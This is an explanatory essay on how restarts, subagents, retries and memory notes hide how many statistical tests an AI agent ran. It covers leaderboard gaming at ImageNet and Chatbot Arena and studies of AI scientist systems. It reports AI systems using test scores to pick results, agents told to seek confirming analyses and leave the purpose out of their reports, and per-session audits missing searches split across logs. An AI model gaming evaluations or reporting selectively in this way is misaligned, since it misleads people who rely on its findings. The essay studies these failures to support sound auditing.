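# How restarts, subagents and shared memory hide the number of statistical tests an AI agent ran, and how tests can be counted per dataset

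## Why the number of tests matters and how a per-session count loses it

AI agents now do a lot of ordinary data analysis. An agent is a language model that can read files and write and run code. Someone gives it a dataset and a question, and it tries analyses until it has something to report. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used such agents.

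Most of these analyses end in a statistical test. How much weight the reported test deserves depends on its multiplicity, which is the number of tests from which the agent chose it or could have chosen it. Several research groups have therefore proposed penalizing agents for each test, which requires counting the tests. The count can be kept per session, meaning one continuous stretch of an agent's work with its own context and log. But a per-session count returns to zero whenever the search moves to a new session, while a count attached to the dataset continues.

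### Tests, thresholds and families

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, such as that a drug does nothing. The analyst computes a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a threshold, by convention often 0.05, the analyst calls the result significant and rejects the null hypothesis. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. The American Statistical Association warned against this misreading in the six principles listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016).

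When the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value falls at or below any threshold α with probability at most α. This guarantee holds when the analyst chose the analysis before looking at the data. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of an agent that studies how a minimum wage affects employment and can look at either teenagers or adults. If the agent picks teenagers because their estimated response is larger, the p-value for teenagers loses its guarantee, because the agent used the same data to choose the test and to compute its result. This can happen even if the agent coded the test correctly, described it accurately and was not looking for a favourable answer.

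The risk of a false positive grows quickly with the number of tests. If m tests are independent (the outcome of one gives no information about the others) and every null hypothesis is true, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − α)^m, where α is the significance threshold. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, calculates that at a threshold of 0.05 this probability is about 23% for five tests, over 64% for twenty and over 99% for a hundred. At the same threshold, a system that tests two thousand hypotheses overnight would get roughly a hundred significant results even if every null hypothesis were true.

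To control false positives across many tests, an analyst first decides which tests belong together. Statisticians call this set a family, and choosing the right one can be hard. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the reported discoveries, or E[V / max(R, 1)], where V is the number of false positives and R is the total number of rejections. The FDR is the more lenient standard. A researcher who reports a hundred discoveries at an FDR of 5% expects about five of them to be wrong, while an FWER of 5% allows a one-in-twenty chance of even one false positive. If every null hypothesis in the family is true, the two rates are equal because every discovery is false.

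The simplest way to limit the FWER is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. To keep the FWER at or below 5% across twenty tests, each test's p-value must be at most 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound). Twenty tests at 0.0025 add up to 0.05, so the limit holds whether or not the tests are independent. The stricter threshold also means that detecting a real effect requires stronger evidence.

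All of this requires knowing m, the number of tests, so *The ASA Statement on p-values* (2016) asks researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, along with every analysis and every p-value. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who sat on the statement's committee, replied in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016) that this is not enough, because a valid p-value also depends on the analyses the researchers would have done if the data had been different. If an agent looks at a chart and then runs one test, the count is one, but the number of tests it could have chosen with different data may be much larger, so a count of the tests run is best read as a minimum.

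### Charging an agent for its tests

A multiplicity charge is a penalty for running a test. It can be a stricter threshold, a fee, a requirement for new data, or a deduction from an error budget, which is a total allowance for false positives that tests use up.

In *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026) count each trading rule an agent invents against a fixed budget. A research programme has a lifetime budget of 1, and each new rule receives a share π of it at registration. Only returns after registration count as evidence for the rule. The programme promotes a rule once its evidence score, which starts at 1, reaches 1/(απ). With α at 0.05, a rule that held the whole budget would need a score of 20, and one of 24 rules with equal shares would need 480. Since the shares never add up to more than 1, the union bound keeps the chance of ever promoting a worthless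 rule at or below α, however similar the rules are. A dropped rule's share does not return to the budget, because the rule could already have been promoted by luck, and a restarted rule needs a new share.

In 3,000 simulated histories where no rule had any edge, repeated testing without a charge promoted at least one rule 94.5% of the time, and the charged version never did. But the charge also made real edges harder to detect. In simulations with a genuine edge of about 14% a year before costs, the charged version found the rule 70% of the time, after a median of 2,327 trading sessions, roughly nine years. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses "charge" in the same sense, for the amount an agent's proposed updates to itself use up from an error budget that shifts from round to round.

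Human analysts also run too many tests, but agents deserve particular attention, mostly because they make each test so quick and inexpensive. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, describe an agent that helps staff at Meta analyse online experiments. Analyst hours used to limit how long anyone could search for a good result. With the agent, testing another metric or time window takes one request and a few seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) says that in experiments on agents themselves, trying one more configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, and there are thousands of defensible configurations to choose from. A multiplicity penalty restores a limit on searching that slow work used to impose by accident. Meta's remedy is to audit completed sessions for searches across metrics or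 time windows and for data exclusions made after the fact. The audit examines each session separately, so it would catch a search spread over several sessions only if something linked them.

False positives also do more damage inside an automated loop. Michael Scott Lindon of Netflix points out in *ERCIM News* that an agent that draws a false conclusion bases its next hypotheses on it.

However, machine-learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years with less overfitting (fitting the quirks of particular data) than theory would allow. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let agents search freely against validation data on eight datasets, then passed each strategy to a fresh agent in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens, a few dozen word fragments. The fresh agents largely matched the original performance, so little of it can have come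 from quirks of the validation data. But seven of the eight validation sets held between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and the eighth held five million tokens of text. When the researchers gave the agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation score exceeded performance on untouched data by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints. An agent that looks for a responsive subgroup in a small clinical trial has far less data to protect it from overfitting, so the case for correcting for the number of tests is stronger there.

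### What a session log holds, and how a search outgrows it

According to Anthropic's *Work with sessions*, part of the manual for building on its coding agent Claude Code, a session's saved history contains the user's prompt, every tool call (each command the agent ran), every tool result and every response. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work over many sessions, defines a session as a bounded run with a task prompt, a set of tools and a termination condition, and defines the record of what the agent did as append-only. An auditor could use such a record to count the tests within one session quite well.

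Searches often go on for longer than that. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that tuned Amazon's book recommendations for twelve weeks. The work took more than 220 experiments over 21 runs, far more than fits in a context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A search like this can end up spread across several logs in four ways, all of them ordinary in how people use agents.

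The simplest way to lose the count is to start a new session, which has no memory of earlier ones beyond what someone puts in its prompt. For work that moves between machines, Anthropic suggests capturing the results that matter, such as analysis output and decisions, and passing them into a fresh session, which it says is often more robust than moving transcripts around. This is sensible engineering advice, but the new log then contains the finding without any of the tests that came before it. Forking a session causes a milder version of the problem. It copies the session's history into a second one, so both logs contain the earlier tests, but each lacks any tests the other branch runs afterwards.

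Parallel subagents scatter the record of tests across separate logs. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts, with its own context. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains that a subagent's intermediate tool calls and results stay inside it, that only its final message returns to the parent, and that its transcript goes into a separate file. By default, up to 20 can run at once, nested three layers deep. If 20 subagents each run ten tests, the parent's log contains 20 summaries but none of the 200 tests, and each subagent's log contains only its own ten. Claude Code does total spending across the whole tree, so a spending cap on a query includes the requests of all its subagents. A cap on statistical tests would need the same kind of total.

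Retries can also hide tests. When a run (one attempt at a whole task) crashes, hits a limit or ends with nothing to show, the operator starts it again. Resuming the old session keeps the history in one place, but starting over produces a second log that records only the second attempt. Not every retry adds to the multiplicity. In one of the Amazon runs, 11 of 30 iterations failed, mostly because the evaluation program timed out, and an experiment that returns no result cannot produce a false positive. A retry after someone has seen disappointing results does add to the multiplicity. Benhamou and colleagues build this distinction into their ledger, the record of tests from which they compute charges. Replaying an update after a crash returns the stored entry without a new charge, while restarting the evidence for a rule counts as a new test.

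Persistent notes are files or memory stores that outlast a session and that later sessions read. Claude Code keeps such notes by default on a user's own machine. According to Anthropic's documentation on memory, the model saves what it judges useful for a future conversation, and the software deletes old transcripts after a retention period but keeps the notes. A note about the one promising result can therefore remain after the only record of the failures around it has been deleted. Agents may write such notes without being asked, as Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) found in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* when coding agents left messages for "future runs". The later session's log shows the agent reading the note, but not what the note left out.

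All of this can happen without any person or agent trying to hide anything. People start fresh sessions because context runs out and use subagents because they are faster. Lindon similarly argues that agents reproduce selective reporting without intending to, by optimising for finding an answer.

### Two worked examples

Suppose an agent analyzes a dataset in ten sessions, running 20 independent tests in each, and every null hypothesis is true. In each session, the agent correctly applies the Bonferroni correction, dividing 0.05 by 20 to get a threshold of 0.0025, so the session's FWER is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)^20, or 4.9%. An auditor who read any one session's log would find no error. But over all 200 tests, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)^200, or about 39%. To keep that probability under 5% with the same correction, the agent would have to use a threshold of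 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025 for every test, which can't be calculated from one session's log alone.

In the second example, a company tries a new price in 20 separate regions, and the price makes no difference in any of them. In session one, the agent tests all 20 regions and writes a note that region 14 looks the most promising because it had the smallest p-value. In session two, the agent reads the note and tests only region 14, on the same data, at a threshold of 0.05. It gets the same p-value as before. Because that p-value was the smallest of 20, the probability that it falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. But the log of session two shows only one test, with a hypothesis stated beforehand, so the result looks like a confirmation with a 5% error rate.

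Even if session one corrected for all 20 tests and reported that no p-value was below 0.0025, its note about region 14 would still have left session two with a 64% chance of a false positive. Notes can pass on a finding without the number of tests behind it. If the note had recorded that region 14 was the best of 20, session two could have used the 0.0025 threshold, or tested region 14 on new data, where a threshold of 0.05 would give a 5% chance of a false positive.

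Both the 39% and the 64% assume independent tests, but tests on one dataset often overlap because they share customers or measure related outcomes. If all twenty tests in the second example always gave the same answer, the true figure would be 5%. The union bound, which multiplies the number of tests by the threshold, gives a maximum chance of a false positive that holds whether or not the tests are independent. In the first example, this maximum is 200 × 0.0025 = 50%, or 5% with the threshold of 0.00025. In the second, it is 20 × 0.05 = 100%, which is uninformative, or 5% with a threshold of 0.0025. Calculating the bound requires the total number of tests, which is 200 in the first example, where each log holds 20, and 20 in the second, where the log behind the reported result holds one.

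## Leaderboards that limit submissions per account: ImageNet in 2015 and Chatbot Arena in 2025

Split test counts were a problem in machine-learning research well before AI agents. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on data the organiser controls, so each submission works like a test on that data. Someone who submits many versions and reports only the best has run many tests, but counting by account or showing only the published entry can hide most of them. In 2015, a team from the Chinese search company Baidu broke ImageNet's rules by spreading its submissions over many accounts. In 2025, Meta tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before releasing one, and the site's operator allowed this testing.

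### Thirty accounts on the ImageNet server

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge was a contest in recognising what photographs show. The organisers kept the test on a separate server with limited access because anyone who knows the test set can tune a model to it, as Matthew Zeiler of the AI company Clarifai said in Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015). Each competitor could submit at most twice a week.

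On 19 May 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that an unnamed group had got around this limit by creating several accounts. On 2 June, ImageNet (2015) identified the group as Baidu. The team had submitted at least 200 times from at least 30 accounts between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 times over five days in March.

That averages about seven submissions per account over 24 weeks, compared with the 48 that the rule allowed. Each account could have stayed within the limit even on the busy days in March, since 30 accounts could make 60 submissions in a week. An organiser who checked each account separately might have found no violation, although the team made about four times as many submissions as the rule allowed.

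The organisers noticed the irregularities on 14 May but did not explain how they noticed them. Their statement included a graph of submissions from all the accounts they had linked to the team. They said that testing so often lets a team pick the best of many very similar solutions and use the test data to decide which methods to develop next. The second advantage is harder to undo because it carries over into later models.

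According to The Register (2015), Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, slightly below Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%. The organisers told the Baidu team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' results, and asked it not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. The request covered every task in the challenge because the tasks share some data.

Ren Wu, who led Baidu's team, apologised for the team's "mistake", and the team added a note to its research paper. After an internal inquiry, Baidu told its staff that Wu had directed junior engineers to exceed the weekly limit. The company dismissed Wu, who told a reporter that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless (AIwire, 2015).

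### 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. A model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of the time.

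Companies can also test unreleased models on the site under code names. *Celebrating Community Impact*, a post by the site's operator, LMArena, reports more than 300 of these tests alongside more than 400 public models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million head-to-head comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering 243 public models from 42 providers. The published data left out private tests, so the researchers collected another 5,864 comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models who they were. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had 16 more on the separate leaderboard for models that read images. The abstract of the paper's conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked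 second.

The count relies on models' answers about their own identity, in a few cases on a single answer, and these answers can be wrong. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. The collection period also coincided with Meta's launch, so the researchers may have undercounted models from companies that released theirs at other times. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Still, LMArena's published reply disputes several of the paper's claims but not the figure of 27.

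The entry Meta published caused a separate dispute. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the listed model was a version customised to appeal to human voters.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, whose typical size is the standard error. If the errors are normally distributed, a single score has about a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard errors above the true score. If the errors are also independent, the best of the 27 scores has about a 46% chance of being that far above it, calculated as 1 − 0.9772^27, the same formula as for the family-wise error rate.

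On average, the best of the 27 scores is about two standard errors above its true value. Singh and colleagues calculate a standard error of 6.34 points for an Arena score based on 3,000 votes, so the winning variant would score about 13 points too high. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of variants.

| Equally good variants | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess in Arena points, at 3,000 votes each | Chance that the best score is over two standard errors too high |
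|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 21% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 13 | 46% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 68% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 17 | 99% |

The excess grows quickly at first and then slowly. Singh and colleagues estimate it with the formula √(2 ln N), which is accurate only for very large N and gives 2.6 standard errors for 27 variants. The table assumes independent errors, which is reasonable on Arena because each variant collects its own votes. On ImageNet, all 200 submissions were scored on the same test images, and similar models tend to fail on the same images, so choosing among them probably gained Baidu less than the last row shows.

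To check the effect on the real site, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a company that could publish either score would choose 1069.

Real variants also differ in quality, so the gain from selection is larger and more defensible. In a simulation where the variants' true scores varied, Singh and colleagues found that the best of 20 scored about 50 points above the average variant. They also work through a case with 50 variants, 3,000 votes each, and true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points. By the exact calculation, the best measured score would average about 47 points above the typical variant. About 43 of those points would be real, because the chosen variant would usually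 be one of the better ones, and about four would be luck.

Picking the best variant is therefore partly ordinary product development. Luck is a statistical problem, but the objection to the other 43 points is mostly about fairness, because a competitor who submits one model can't choose among variants. A variant can also win more votes on Arena without being better at much else.

### The operator's reply and the later rules

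In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena argued that the researchers chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table for equally good variants. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test several variants if the site had capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

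LMArena's best argument is that a chosen variant's inflated score shrinks as new votes arrive. A variant wins the private comparison partly because its early votes happened to be favourable, and votes cast after the choice don't have this bias. If the site keeps the old votes in the average, adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would cut a 13-point excess to about 6.5 points. Dropping the old votes would remove the excess at once. ImageNet couldn't correct its scores this way because its test images stayed the same.

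Singh and colleagues wanted Chatbot Arena to publish the score of every variant it tests, with no option to withdraw a score, and to cap the number of variants each provider can test privately at a time, for example at three. They argued that a separate cap for each type or size of model would be impossible to audit, because the site reaches many models only through the provider's own servers.

LMArena relied on fresh votes instead. It first proposed marking a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The rule it adopted is broader and less specific. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 the site has marked the score of any model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. By April 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and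 Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also required a provider that wanted a score listed at an early release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models were identical.

The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets providers test multiple variants and receive the results privately. It sets no fixed cap on the number of variants and does not require anyone to publish how many were tested for a release. A reader therefore can't tell which row of the table applies to a preliminary score.

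### The Ladder and the problem of identity

A leaderboard can also limit what each submission reveals. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that shows a new score only when it beats the competitor's previous best by more than a step size set by the organiser. With a step size of 0.01 and a previous best error rate of 0.20, a submission that measures 0.195 leaves the displayed score at 0.20. A submission that measures 0.183 changes it to 0.18, because the leaderboard rounds to the nearest step.

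This works because competitors can tune their models to the hidden labels only through the scores they get back. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so with a step of 0.01 the displayed score can improve only about 100 times, however many models a competitor submits. Every other reply repeats a number the competitor already has. The feedback can therefore lead a competitor to submit only a limited number of different sequences of models, and a union bound over all of them limits the error.

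Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's displayed score has an error of at most order (log k / n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test examples. On an ordinary leaderboard, a competitor who exploits the feedback can produce an error of order √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes that error ten times larger, but raises the Ladder's error bound by only about 26%.

Blum and Hardt also reran a real contest on the competition site Kaggle, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's ranking was very close to the original, and the differences were not statistically significant. Because the original contest had little overfitting, this mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition. The evidence that it protects a leaderboard comes from the proof and a simulated attack, in which the ordinary leaderboard's scores became badly biased while the Ladder's barely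 changed.

If the organiser runs a separate Ladder for each team, the guarantee assumes that nobody uses several accounts, as Blum and Hardt note. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, extends the proof to a competitor with M accounts, with an error limit of order (M log k / n)^(1/3). With 30 accounts, the number that ImageNet linked to Baidu's team, the limit is about three times looser than with one, and getting back to the one-account limit would take 30 times as much test data. This is a worst-case limit, so the actual error may be smaller. Zheng also points out that the Ladder works no better than an ordinary leaderboard against a competitor who opens a new account for every submission, because there is never a previous best to beat.

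The same would happen with agents if the organiser kept a separate previous best for each session, because every new session or subagent would be shown its first score. Keeping one previous best for each person or company would help only if the organiser could tell which sessions belonged to the same one, which at ImageNet meant linking 30 accounts.

Blum and Hardt describe another version that does not need this information. The organiser runs one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard and checks every new submission against each rank in turn, starting from the top. A new account then has to beat scores already on the board, whoever submitted them. *The Everlasting Database* (2018) also does not rely on identities. It charges for each query regardless of who asks, on the grounds that determined users can always create extra accounts or work in groups.

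## AI scientist systems that choose among several runs

An AI scientist system takes a research topic, proposes hypotheses, writes and runs the experiments, and drafts a paper. It tries many versions of an experiment and builds on the one that looks best, which automates the kind of choice a company on Chatbot Arena makes when it picks its best variant. Its operators may also run the whole system several times and keep only the best paper.

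### Which run the systems chose

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose among several runs. Agent Laboratory can work alone or with human feedback. The AI Scientist v2 comes from the company Sakana AI and several universities.

Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. They fit models on the training data, choose among them using the validation data, and use the test data once, to measure the model they chose. If the test score influences the choice, that score is likely to be too high, as on the leaderboards.

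Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle that no model could have seen, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. Each system ran research projects on the puzzle and logged every trial, including the plan, the code and all the scores. From each project's log, the researchers took five candidates that ranked in the same order on every score. They then made a second version of each set with the test scores reversed, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. They gave both versions to the system's own selection step, in which a language model picks the most promising candidate.

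If test scores did not affect selection, the selection step would work the same way on both versions. The researchers used 20 projects and repeated each choice ten times, giving 200 choices per version for each system.

| Candidate's rank on training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
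|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems responded to the test scores, but AI Scientist v2 responded much more strongly. When the test scores were reversed, it chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time, though it had never chosen that candidate before the reversal. Agent Laboratory still chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores most often. Agent Laboratory scores each candidate separately between 0 and 1, while AI Scientist v2 compares all the candidates at once, which may make differences in test scores more prominent.

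The experiment doesn't measure how much this inflates the results in real papers. When all the scores agree, as in the original sets, a system that looked only at validation scores would usually pick the same candidate. Results are inflated when several candidates are about equally good and the system uses the test score to break the tie. Ten repeats of one project are not independent, so the very small p-values that Luo and colleagues report overstate the certainty, although chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 0% to 49%.

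### What an auditor could detect

Luo and colleagues then tested whether another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect this selection bias in an audit of 200 projects, half of which had it. Given only the finished paper, the auditor was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance. It caught 32% of the affected projects and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 70% of the time, catching 67% of the affected projects and wrongly flagging 27% of the others. Averaged over this and three other flaws (poorly chosen benchmarks, test data leaking into training, and misused metrics), adding the logs and code raised accuracy from 51% to 74%.

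The logs and code therefore doubled the auditor's detection rate with almost no increase in false alarms. But the auditor still missed a third of the cases, and a larger share of its flags would be wrong if the problem were rarer. If one project in ten had the problem, that share would be about 78%.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Reviewers can then check the choices made inside a run, because the log contains the rejected trials, but they can't see the first four runs if the operator ran the system five times and submitted only the fifth log.

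### How AI Scientist v2's workshop papers were chosen

The best-known papers from AI Scientist v2 went through this second kind of selection. In 2025, its developers submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers scored one of them 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the workshop's acceptance threshold. The developers withdrew it after review, as they had agreed beforehand.

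*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team chose the three manuscripts it submitted. The system generated about twenty ideas, then about twenty more after the team asked for real-world applications. The team picked three of these roughly forty ideas and ran the full system on each one several times. Each run used a different random seed (a number that sets the program's random choices) and produced a complete manuscript. For each idea, the team read the manuscripts and submitted the one it judged best for coherence and scientific quality.

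The account discloses the selection but omits the number of seeds and manuscripts. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives peer review, and they leave the question of how often it does so to later work. One accepted paper answers the first question, however many manuscripts there were. But the one-in-three acceptance rate applies only to papers that people had picked as the best of a batch, so the rate for a typical manuscript is probably lower. The accepted paper reported a negative result, so the team wasn't selecting for significant findings here.

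The later journal article, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), says that the team picked out the most promising outputs by hand at every stage. They made the final choice by whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code implemented it correctly and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was correct. These criteria are narrower than "scientific quality". Choosing the best science raises the expected review score, but rejecting badly formatted manuscripts reveals little about the findings. Lu and colleagues also point out that without the filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. Readers would need to see those others too to judge the system's usual output.

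### When a retried or crashed run counts as a test

An operator who dislikes a result and restarts the agent has run two tests, because they would have reported the first result if it had looked better. Suppose there is no real effect, and the operator allows up to three independent runs, stopping at the first significant result. The chance of a false positive is then 1 − 0.95^3, or 14%, instead of 5%. This error rate and a multiplicity of three apply even when the first run is significant and the log contains only that run.

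Rerunning identical code on identical data usually gives the same p-value, so it doesn't add a test. A restarted agent, however, may choose different control variables or exclude different records, which makes its second run a new test. A run stopped early after its results are seen also counts as a test, because if an operator stops every run whose first estimate has the wrong sign, the runs that finish are a selected group.

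Runs that crash without leaving a result bias the false positive rate among finished runs if the chance of crashing depends on what the result would have been. Of 1,000 runs with no real effect, about 50 would be significant at a threshold of 0.05. If 30% of runs crash at random, about 35 of the 700 that finish are significant, which is still 5%. But if agents with a significant result finish quickly, while agents without one run extra checks and hit a time limit 60% of the time, all 50 significant runs finish along with 380 of the others. About 12% of the finished runs are then false positives. The time limit has the same effect as deliberately discarding 60% of the nonsignificant results.

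The rule for counting is therefore:

- A run that someone stopped or repeated after a person, an agent or an automatic scorer saw its result counts as a test.
- A run that crashed without a result can be left out only if the cause had nothing to do with the result.
- If the cause is unclear, the run counts.

Counting too many runs makes real effects harder to detect, but it doesn't add false positives. An operator can set a maximum number of launches in advance, say ten, and apply the Bonferroni correction, which gives a threshold of 0.005 for the one test in each run. This works whatever causes the crashes, because a crash can only remove a significant result.

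A system's own labels may not separate runs that failed from runs that produced a result. According to Yamada and colleagues, AI Scientist v2 marks an experiment as "buggy" if its code fails, but also if the code runs and an image-reading model flags a problem with the charts, such as a missing legend. In the second case the experiment has a result and the model was given a chart of it, so a repeat should be counted.

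### Many runs with every result reported

Running an agent many times on one dataset can also show how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices, if someone reports all the results. Researchers used to study this by giving the same data to dozens of human teams, which took months or years to organise.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used 4,946 agent runs to test three hypotheses, each on its own dataset. The hypotheses were that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, that AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and that people who watch more television news have a closer match between their ideology and their policy views. The researchers fixed the quantity each agent had to estimate, so disagreements couldn't come from agents measuring different things. The agents chose everything else, including the control variables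 and the statistical model.

The runs used four language models and five personas, which are instructions about the attitude an agent should take. One persona was neutral, one had the agent expect the hypothesis to be false, and one had it expect the hypothesis to be true. The other two instructed the agent to search for the strongest supporting analysis, without held-out data or any penalty for multiple tests. The more extreme of these also instructed the agent to leave the purpose of the exercise out of its report.

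The agents disagreed widely, and on the television question valid analyses differed even on the direction of the effect. Between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking persona, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. Personas that merely expected the hypothesis to be true differed only modestly from those that expected it to be false.

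A separate AI auditor read each full transcript and approved 3,303 runs, or 67%. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs from the first three personas, but 53% and 57% from the two confirmation-seeking ones. The rejected runs were therefore far from a random sample, like the runs that hit the time limit in the example above. Bertran and colleagues report results with and without the rejected runs. The audit narrowed the differences between personas but didn't remove them, and a reader who saw only the approved runs would underestimate how much the instructions changed the conclusions.

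The audit is a weak point because the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. It rejected only 18% of its own runs, compared with 26% to 48% for the other three models. Sonnet may have done better work, but the design can't rule out leniency. Bertran and colleagues also note that AI analysts may share blind spots, so their range of answers may not match that of human analysts.

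### The agentic bootstrap

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) also recorded the search inside each run. Their agents studied four questions, including whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each agent was given a persona with a prior belief and told to analyse the data rigorously, but was not asked for a particular answer. It fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, seeing all its earlier results, and chose one of the 100 to report. For each question, 20 agents had one persona and 20 had an opposing one, which made 160 reports in total.

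On the immigration question, the average estimates of agents with opposing beliefs differed by 0.020, about 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views on the same data. A gap of 0.008 remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship. The opposing agents got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap grew as they searched and again when they chose which model to report.

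Prior beliefs may have mattered more here than in the study by Bertran and colleagues because the agent had to fit 100 models and then pick one, which gives a belief more opportunity to affect the outcome.

Reviewers mostly found nothing wrong with the reports. A different AI model passed 137 of the 160 (86%). Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics also reviewed each of 40 analyses, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. The reviewers saw a summary about as detailed as a typical publication. They did not agree closely with one another, so the pass rate is rough. But the result fits Luo and colleagues' finding that readers can learn little about selection from a paper alone, since each report could be methodologically sound and still have been chosen from 100.

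Miao and colleagues then used the discarded models to judge how unusual a reported result is. For the immigration question they added a third, neutral persona, which made 60 runs and about 6,000 models, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. They call this method the agentic bootstrap. It gives each reported result an m-value:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

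An m-value measures how unusual a result is among other analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value takes the analysis as fixed. For example, one human team reported a strongly negative effect with a Z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of −12.2. About 1.5% of the agents' analyses were at least that negative, so its m-value was 0.03.

If the human teams' 897 reported analyses had been typical of the agents' set, 5% would have had m-values below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, including 40% of the statistically significant ones, compared with 16.7% of the agents' own significant analyses. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. That is plausible, but about 20% of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, so some may look extreme because the human teams worked differently.

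The m-value also depends on which agents and personas generated the comparison set. When the researchers rebuilt the set with a different company's agent, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold, which is reassuring for this one question. A result can be right despite a small m-value, because few agents may think of the best analysis, or wrong despite a large one, because most agents may share a mistake. An m-value is also not a corrected p-value, which would require replaying the agent's search in a different way.

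### What disclosure changes

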